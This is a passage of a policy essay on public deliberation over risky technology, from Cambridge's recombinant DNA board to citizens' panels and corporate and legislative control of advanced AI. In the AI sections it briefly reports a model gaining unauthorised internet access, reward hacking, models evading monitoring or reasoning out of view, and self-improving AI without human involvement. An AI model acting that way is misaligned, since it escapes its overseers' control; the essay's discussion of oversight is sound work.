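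The rules didn't drive research out of Cambridge, where about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. In 1980 the council recalled the board to study commercial manufacturing, as McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980), and the city went on to regulate companies as well as universities. Robert Alberty, who had been MIT's dean of science, told Spotts that firms liked settling where the disputes were already over. The city's committee still exists, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) kept the ban on work at the highest containment level.

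Spotts contrasts this with San Francisco, where the University of California bought an office building in 1985 without clearly telling the neighbours it would hold laboratories. They sued, the case reached the state's supreme court, and a judge dismissed the last challenge in January 1991. Two cases can't prove a rule, and Cambridge had two famous universities to attract companies. But Cambridge's early consultation took seven months, while the failure to consult in San Francisco led to a dispute that lasted more than five years.

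### The questions the board left out

Park and Thacher, writing for the radical group Science for the People, admired the board but thought its assignment was too narrow. The board dealt only with immediate threats to health, and did not examine who would profit from genetic engineering, how companies and governments would use it, or what it might do to ecosystems and evolution. The board admitted in its report that the larger philosophical issues were outside its assignment. It added that decisions about risky research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

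The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate completely ignored bioterrorism, since almost everyone was worrying about accidents. The later synthesis of horsepox makes this look like a serious omission. A board that had considered deliberate misuse might have wanted controls on publishing methods as well as on laboratories, although a city could hardly have enforced controls on publishing.

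The board also considered only the danger to Cambridge. Scheffler explains that this was partly for legal reasons. Massachusetts cities could act against threats to their own residents' health, so Vellucci and his allies presented a possible danger to everyone as a local one. The head of Harvard's safety committee had said that "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". If he was right, a city of about 100,000 people was deciding for four billion. Its caution would have protected people elsewhere too, but they had no way to object if the city wasn't cautious enough.

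Still, the narrow question had advantages. The members could answer it in 100 hours, and people who disagreed about capitalism or the purpose of science could agree on using weakened bacteria. If the board had also tried to decide whether humanity should engineer life at all, it would probably have split, and the council might have ignored it.

### Panels on genome editing

A technology that could affect everyone seems to need a panel with members from around the world. *Malleable Morality* quotes the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, who holds that only inclusive deliberation can give democratic legitimacy to decisions that could affect humanity's future. In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, which means making precise changes to an organism's DNA. At least 100 people from different countries would meet for a week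 or more. They would hear from experts and campaigners, deliberate in small groups and then all together, and write a report. A separate committee would check that the information they received was balanced.

The assembly had still not met in February 2024, when *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* described it as "yet-to-be-implemented". It would have had only one member for every 80 million people and no authority over any government. But its report would still have been hard to dismiss as one country's opinion.

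In 2021, a national jury of about two dozen people met for four days in Australia, and the organisers sent their report to policymakers. Australia kept its criminal ban on changing genes that children would inherit. In Britain in 2022, most members of a national jury of 21 people with experience of genetic conditions wanted the government to consider changing a similar ban, but the government left it in place.

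*A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) describes the first such study in Africa. Thirty South Africans met online on three evenings. An overwhelming majority would allow heritable editing to prevent genetic disease or give immunity to HIV and tuberculosis, and most opposed using it for enhancement. But the participants assumed that the technique was safe and effective, so their answers show what they valued and very little about how much risk they would take.

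Who sits on a panel can matter as much as what evidence it hears. People with a genetic disease in the family know what a treatment could be worth, and have more reason than most to accept danger for it. Their testimony is valuable, but they aren't a representative sample of the people who would share the danger if an edited organism spread.

### Panels on AI

Most panels on AI have discussed how existing products should behave. Several were deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups with briefing papers and experts, and then answers the same questions again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one online about chatbots, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025, Meta, Microsoft and other companies supported a similar forum on AI agents, with members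 of the public in the United States and India.

Belgium convened a panel with a broader brief. Sixty people chosen by lot spent three weekends between February and April 2024 discussing what the European Union should do about AI. But negotiators had settled the main content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met. Its members could still hope to influence how officials applied the law, but they had little chance of changing its content.

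A Taiwanese panel had better timing. In March 2024 about 450 citizens met online for a day, in groups of around ten, to discuss fraud and false information, including scam advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities. They supported requiring advertisers to prove their identity and holding platforms responsible. Parliament moved very quickly, passing an anti-fraud law along these lines in July. The government already wanted to act against scams, so the panel probably influenced the law's content more than the decision to pass one.

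None of these panels had to decide whether anyone should build AI that might escape human control. Scam advertisements are familiar and widely disliked, and a bad law on them can be repealed. A panel on catastrophic risks would need more than a day and would have to deal with expert estimates that differ a hundredfold.

### Whether AI can make deliberation faster and larger

According to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls rarely go beyond a few hundred. A small panel's majority can differ from the public's by chance alone. Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, 45 per cent of citizens would approve a dangerous experiment and 55 per cent would oppose it. If organisers picked members at random and each voted in line with those views, a majority of a nine-member panel would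 approve the experiment 38 per cent of the time. A panel of 101 would do so 16 per cent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Requiring a two-thirds vote would solve most of this problem without a larger panel, because two-thirds of 101 members would almost never approve. The better reason for large panels is that more people could take part. If only 100 people can join, nearly everyone exposed to a risk has to leave the deliberation to strangers.

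Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help by translating, summarising thousands of comments, and keeping discussions civil. They don't think it can speed up deliberation itself, because people need time to understand one another and change their minds. Cambridge's experience only partly supports this view. The board's 100 hours of hearings and discussion took about four months, but would fit into two and a half working weeks. Paying members to sit full-time, as courts do with jurors, might save more time than any software, but members would have fewer evenings to read and reflect, and consultants would have less time to answer their questions.

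The best-known early experiment came from Google DeepMind in 2024. Its "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, took the opinions of small groups of people in Britain on political questions and drafted statements that each group might endorse. Members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, which the system then revised. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended up less divided. That lead is modest, but one program can serve thousands of groups at once.

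*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they disagreed with. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on three employment issues, including the minimum wage. Participants could then explore a chart of other people's predicted positions and listen to the experiences behind them. Among 181 participants, using the chart increased trust, understanding and the sense that the decision was legitimate, although everyone saw decisions go against their preferences. It didn't consistently make them more willing to engage with people they disagreed with.

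This is encouraging, but people can feel that a decision is legitimate when it isn't. A government that imposed a risk without asking anyone could use the same chart to make people feel better about it.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that speak for people. Each of 746 participants helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their views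 more when they took part directly.

Having agents represent people could help with secrecy. An agent could in principle examine confidential safety records that a company would never show to 1,000 strangers, and argue for its owner's priorities without revealing what the records contain. The owner would then have to trust a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

The agents also created new inequalities. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence if it spoke later, if it ran on the model Claude Opus 5, or if its owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Richer citizens could therefore gain influence by paying for a particular model, and more skilful ones by how they instruct their agents. In an earlier round, where agents wrote policies in open-ended prose, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Such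 easy agreement is of little use when the purpose of a discussion is to find out what could go wrong. The participants in the main study never debated with other people, so we can't tell from its results how agents compare with a real assembly.

Large panels also produce more ideas than each participant can realistically read. If 10,000 people each contribute one idea, reading them all at ten seconds each takes 28 hours. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that software therefore has to choose which ideas each person sees and how to summarise the rest. Nobody has settled what a fair choice or summary would be. Enríquez and colleagues note that AI summaries often under-represent minority views. This is unfair to the minority, and in a decision about a dangerous laboratory it could be fatal to everyone, because the most important comment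 might come from the one technician who knows that the air filters don't work.

### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, review how researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in democratic decisions. The models summarise what people say, combine opinions into a joint statement, predict how individuals would vote, and moderate discussions. Lazar and Manuali conclude that LLMs should be kept well away from formal decision-making, but can help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

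Critics of letting machines perform democratic tasks have two main reasons. The first is that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, and that value is lost when a machine performs them for us. If a model predicted a citizen's vote perfectly and cast it for her, the result would be the same, but she would not have taken part in governing herself. The second is that people with unequal power and deeply opposed values need a procedure that everyone can see is fair. A losing voter can check a count of hands, but not why a model summarized the views of 10,000 people in a particular sentence.

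In one experiment, 84 per cent of participants said that an AI-written statement captured their view of abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. That is an impressive result for a summary, but it would be a poor reason to skip a vote, because the remaining 16 per cent might object strongly and the others might still disagree about what the law should be.

The argument is strongest against letting models combine opinions or cast votes. It is weaker against letting them translate, because a member who can't follow the discussion has no real say in it. Summaries fall between the two, since a human secretary can slant a summary too, and nobody could hire enough secretaries for 100,000 participants. A reasonable compromise would be to let a model draft a summary, let participants correct it and see the original comments, and leave the decision to a human vote.

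Even moderating gives the model some power, because it can persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debating champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Those systems were trying to persuade, whereas a moderator would be told to stay neutral. But a small slant in how a model explained the options could sway many groups in the same direction. As the jury theorem implies, adding more groups would not correct an error they all shared.

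Persuasive skill was a problem before AI. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured recombinant DNA had the more polished argument, though the data also supported them. The board could protect itself by hearing their opponents at length. A panel that used AI could do something similar by running different models in different groups and comparing the results. It should not rely on a model from a company whose products it was judging. A similar worry about money arose in Cambridge in 1977, when Vellucci wanted Harvard and MIT to pay for the new safety committee and another councillor suggested that this would be a conflict of interest, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The city later charged permit holders for the committee.

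### Mandates, questions and ignored answers

Critics object that voters can't elect or remove the members of a citizens' panel. This objection is serious for panels that make binding decisions, including the chambers chosen by lot that some philosophers propose for future generations. It is much weaker against the Cambridge board, which only advised. Nine elected councillors voted on the board's recommendations, and residents could have voted those councillors out at the next election.

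A panel's claim to speak for the public also depends on how organisers find its members. Even random invitations leave out people who decline. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than one in ten replied. The organisers then chose members to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education, home region and attitude to climate change, as *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies* describes. This method can't correct for characteristics that aren't on the list, such as a greater trust in government among people who answer official letters.

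Another objection is that whoever sets the question can largely determine the answer. The British assembly had to say *how* the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, so it could not recommend a different target without going beyond its brief. According to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, the Australian jury considered "under what conditions" human genome editing might be acceptable. A juror could answer "none", but the wording encourages jurors to look for acceptable conditions. Similarly, companies that ask the public how their chatbots should behave have already decided to build them.

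Organisers can also influence a panel by choosing its witnesses. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides at the Cambridge council's hearings. The review board was less exposed to this because it could seek its own information and advice. Other panels could limit organisers' influence further by letting members rewrite the question by majority vote, or by having supporters and opponents of a technology agree on the wording beforehand. A panel on an existential risk should ask whether the project is worth its danger before asking how to make it safer, since safeguards matter only if the project is worth doing.

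The last objection is that governments ignore panels when they dislike the results. The British parliament did not commit to any of the climate assembly's recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but he then rejected some, and the French parliament weakened others. Members give up weekends to learn a difficult subject, so ignoring them may leave them more cynical than if nobody had consulted them.

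In Cambridge, the same board advised both the city and the federal government. The city enacted nearly all of the board's recommendations on local laboratories within seven weeks. The board recommended that the federal government extend NIH's rules to industry, keep a register of laboratory workers and pay to monitor their health, but private companies remained outside NIH's rules.

The board was equally competent in both cases, but only the city had asked for its advice and had the power to act on it. The city also faced a deadline, because its moratorium was about to expire and the councillors had to decide what would replace it. A national parliament would face similar pressure if dangerous work stayed suspended until it had voted on a panel's report.

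## Who decides about advanced AI

No country has halted the development of advanced AI as Cambridge halted its riskier DNA experiments. Companies keep training more capable models while legislators and voters argue, so a few executives and directors still make most of the important decisions.

### Who holds each decision

An AI company has to decide whether to train a more capable model, let its staff use it, and release it, and whether to stop. Internal use probably gets the least public attention. But staff can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and some developers fear this could lead to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A law that covered only released products would not prevent that.

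| Decision | Who makes it in the United States | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | The company | Congress could require a licence but doesn't |
| Use it internally | The company | California makes large developers report on the risks |
| Release it | The company | The European Commission can restrict a model within the EU |
| Stop | The company | A court or legislature could order it |

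Courts have played little part so far. Plaintiffs are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop AI development, according to a headline in the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally have to show a concrete and imminent injury of their own, which is hard to do when the danger threatens everyone and experts disagree about how likely it is.

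State officials have had slightly more influence. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on several conditions, including that a safety committee could block the release of a model. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so they had some very indirect control, although the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

The federal government has mostly left the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but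 it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

This arrangement arguably has some democratic basis, since Americans elected a president who opposes new AI rules. But few people choose a president for his AI policy, and people in other countries had no vote.

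### What the companies have said and done

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three leaders of OpenAI wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they didn't know how to arrange this. They suggested an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, and perhaps an agreed limit on how much AI could improve each year. But they thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be too risky and difficult.

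OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways of gathering public input, but none of the experiments could bind the company. In 2026, Altman was still asking for a body like the IAEA, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

The companies have also paused some of their own work. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. That November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

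Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making AI act as people intend). Amodei argued in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that the delay of at least six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

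Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The author still believes the company delayed something, because it had already told investors so in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing new models in the meantime.

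AI companies can let independent researchers examine their work. Anthropic invited the nonprofit METR to review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate was valuable, but it depended on Anthropic's invitation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the companies haven't given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

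The pauses show that executives can stop when they want to. Citizens had no way to start a pause, extend it, or apply it to the companies that kept going.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also complained that when OpenAI paused in September, it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

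They want to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its recent models. If he uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from about 37 to about 45 per cent. Over the course of this seemingly small gain, the models went from fluent conversation to transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because each benchmark becomes useless once models have mastered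 it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity reflects only pretraining, while reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks:

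| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure. For instance, a company might exclude the kind of text used in the test from training, so that its model scored worse without losing much useful ability. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its reward instead of doing what people want.

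Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working on site. This is closer to OpenAI's position than it looks, since Altman and Brockman also want other tests. Kaplan also accepts their concern that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't read it.

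### Who would set and enforce the limit

Neither company's measure can establish what level of AI capability is too high. In the post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He and Brockman did not name a body that would make this decision or punish a company that ignored it. Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI has so far suggested a measurable condition for a trigger, but it has not said who would act on it or what would happen by default.

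The companies could set the limit themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI has connected its proposal to the regular meetings on safety standards that companies promised under the White House accord. Letting the companies decide would be fast, and they know the technology best. But they would be deciding how much risk everyone else should take, and any of them could leave the agreement. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law.

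A national agency could enforce the limit on companies in its own country. Amodei (2026) proposes such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Mynavi News explains, his plan would require companies to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and authorities could block any of these steps if the danger was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend that wait. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would be effective, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed little.

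An international agency could in principle cover everyone, but the IAEA is a less reassuring model than OpenAI suggested. It can inspect nuclear sites, but it has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, which lead in AI, can both veto action there.

Under either a national or an international scheme, elected legislators could decide what level of risk requires a halt, and specialists could decide whether a particular model has reached it.

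### What polls show

Most polls on AI find that Americans are worried about it and want rules. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally. The question is neutral, but it doesn't mention regulation or catastrophe, so the answers can't show what people want done.

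In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, so some respondents may have wanted strict privacy rules without worrying about extinction.

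The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who would accept the technology under those conditions and people who would never accept it. The phrase "proven safe" also makes caution easy to endorse because it leaves out what people might lose by waiting for proof.

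Changing the wording of a poll question can shift the results by several points. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In at least one version of the question, it first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause. Across the versions, support ranged from 58 to 61 per cent and opposition from 19 to 23 per cent. The research group Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 American adults about a pause in more neutral terms, and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Support led by 26 points, compared with at least 35 in YouGov's results. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, which suggests that YouGov's wording accounted for only part of the support it found.

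All these polls predate the AI incidents and company pauses of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. They also record quick answers rather than considered ones. A legislator can reasonably infer from them that the public wants caution, but not where it would set the limit.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably. More than 133,000 people had signed the statement by the time Rost wrote about it.

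Under the second condition, the ban would remain as long as most people didn't want superintelligence, even if every AI researcher agreed it was safe. This makes sense if citizens may reject a technology for reasons other than its danger, such as not wanting to live in a world where machines outthink them.

The statement does not define strong buy-in. A narrow majority in an American poll would hardly be enough, since the technology could affect everyone, but requiring majority support in every country would give any one population a veto. It is also unclear what would count as a scientific consensus, since specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about extinction risk after months of debate.

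The two conditions apply only to lifting the ban, so governments could impose it without meeting either. One defense of this difference is that imposing a ban is easier to reverse than lifting one, but reversing it would not help people who had already died waiting for a cure.

### Bills and elections

American legislators have so far done more to protect the right to regulate AI than to regulate it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then, California and New York had decided to require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

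Legal definitions of advanced AI can quickly become outdated. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but IT之家 reports that Kaplan has disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that. The company still has duties under the law if it has trained any model above the threshold, but some of those duties may not apply to a new, more capable model trained below it.

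Congress may soon become more active on AI. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders want a bill after midterm elections in which voters were reportedly "unhappy about AI", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants to slow development, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Trump could veto legislation for either proposal.

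The elections don't show which of these approaches voters prefer. Each voter chose between candidates with positions on dozens of issues, and someone unhappy about AI may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or extinction. Campaign money makes the results even harder to interpret. Brockman, who wants society to decide how capable AI should become, has helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for light national regulation instead of stricter state laws. Wanting society to decide is consistent with trying to persuade it, but very few other citizens can spend as much on persuasion.

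British voters have had a clearer choice, but it has had little effect. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. The government still hadn't introduced a bill when the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. Lords debates can draw attention to an issue but are not binding.

The United Nations began a slower process in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. They include many countries that have no AI industry but whose people would share the danger of a catastrophe. But both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can stop a developer from training a model.

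### How much power a consultation gives away

Companies that consult the public rarely promise to do what it asks. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to describe the difference. Their Democracy Levels framework ranks decisions by how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a new model, the levels would look like this:

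| Level | What the democratic process can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Advise when asked | A panel makes recommendations and the company interprets them |
| L2 | Write a decision that takes effect by default | The panel's release conditions apply unless the board vetoes them under a procedure it published beforehand |
| L3 | Make a binding decision | The panel can refuse the release |
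| L4 | Make binding decisions that start automatically | Every model above a certain capability goes to a panel |
| L5 | Govern the process itself | Several public bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Anthropic edited the results into a constitution (a document describing how a model should behave) and used it to train a research model. It later used one clause in training a model for customers. Ovadya and colleagues think this was arguably a move from L0 to L1. The process would have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its rules for editing and rejecting principles in advance, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

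Anthropic's consultation also covered only how an AI should behave. An organisation can be at L3 for decisions about its chatbot's tone while still at L0 for all decisions that might cause a catastrophe.

A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of a process, including whether its members are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. They warn that giving a poor process more power could bind everyone to a bad decision.

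Under one proposal, a council of 100 citizens would choose the constitutions of AI models. If companies had to use the constitutions it chose, the council would be at L3 or above. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would be missing from fewer than 1 per cent of randomly selected councils. But a group that makes up 1 per cent would be missing from about 37 per cent of them, so the council would need to hear from small minorities in other ways.

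Such a council would have real power only if it could amend the drafts or commission its own. Otherwise, a company that wrote all the options could leave out the ones it disliked. The council's choice would also matter only to the extent that training made the model follow the constitution. To address existential risk, someone would still have to decide whether developers understood training well enough to build the model at all.

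### The case against putting AI to a vote

Opponents of voting on technology often begin with inventions that voters would have stopped. New technologies have visible risks and uncertain benefits, and the people who would gain most may not know it yet. Someone who will fall ill in ten years doesn't campaign today for the drug that would save her. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could bring many such cures forward, a majority that voted to delay it could cause a great many deaths without ever learning who had died as a result.

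In 1998 about two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and the release of any modified organism. In 2005 about 56 per cent approved a much narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has repeatedly extended it, although scientists have found little evidence that approved crops are more dangerous than ordinary ones. The Swiss were probably too cautious about crops, but they were also able to tell a useful technology from one they could do without. They had months of public debate before each vote, which few poll respondents get.

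People would not have to vote on every invention. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for democratic decisions when a choice affects third parties, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Most AI products don't meet all three conditions, but a training run that might lead to human extinction does.

A related objection is that people already vote with their money. Customers can cancel a subscription, and investors can sell their shares. Markets reflect these choices every day and in much more detail than elections held every few years, and nobody has to accept the majority's choice.

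Letting customers decide through their purchases works well when the buyer bears the risk. Suppose a billion customers fund a project with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Each customer's purchase then accounts for a one in a trillion chance. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected harm to her is a thousandth of a cent, so she will buy a product worth $100 to her. But if we value everyone's life equally, her purchase also imposes about $80,000 of expected harm on the other eight billion people. She could sensibly buy the product and also vote to ban the project.

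Share prices also don't clearly show whether investors reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

The objection with the most support in government is that if American voters stopped their own companies, China could take the lead, and neither government would have consulted the world's citizens. Amodei gives this as one reason why a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the idea an attempt to preserve American dominance. A democracy that gave up its lead to an autocracy might lose its say over AI altogether.

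How much of its lead the US would lose by delaying depends on how China keeps up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy and learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

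These are one analyst's estimates, and a long pause would surely let China catch up, but the estimates suggest that Americans have time for a few months of deliberation. The two governments also seem open to some cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A race is a poor reason to hurry if both sides expect that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it.

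The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more principled objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that wider public participation in AI decisions often isn't needed for legitimacy, because most of these decisions don't involve the kind of power that requires democratic approval. He adds that participation duplicates the work of legislatures, courts and regulators. It also takes time and money, which people with demanding jobs or young children are least able to spare, so those who are already privileged may dominate. Finally, participants may do what is popular and overlook people who aren't taking part.

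He is right about most uses of AI, and his point about time is a serious problem for any panel that relies on volunteers. Organisers can reduce the unfairness by paying members and choosing them by lot, but this costs more. His claim about power is weaker for existential risks. A company that exposes people to possible extinction is making a decision about their lives that they can't escape, even though it isn't giving them orders. This gives them a claim to help set the terms of that decision.

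Whether participation is redundant depends on what existing institutions can do. Ovadya and colleagues respond to a similar argument by saying that regulators are slow, that no government has authority over every developer, and that some governments want to concentrate power themselves. They see company panels as a way to experiment until governments are ready. Panels are useful for this, but a company can abolish its own panel whenever it becomes inconvenient.

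Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic than ask more people to take part directly. For advanced AI, that would mean an agency that publishes its reasons and holds open hearings, and that the legislature can overrule. The United States would first have to create such an agency, because no American agency has the power to refuse permission for a training run.
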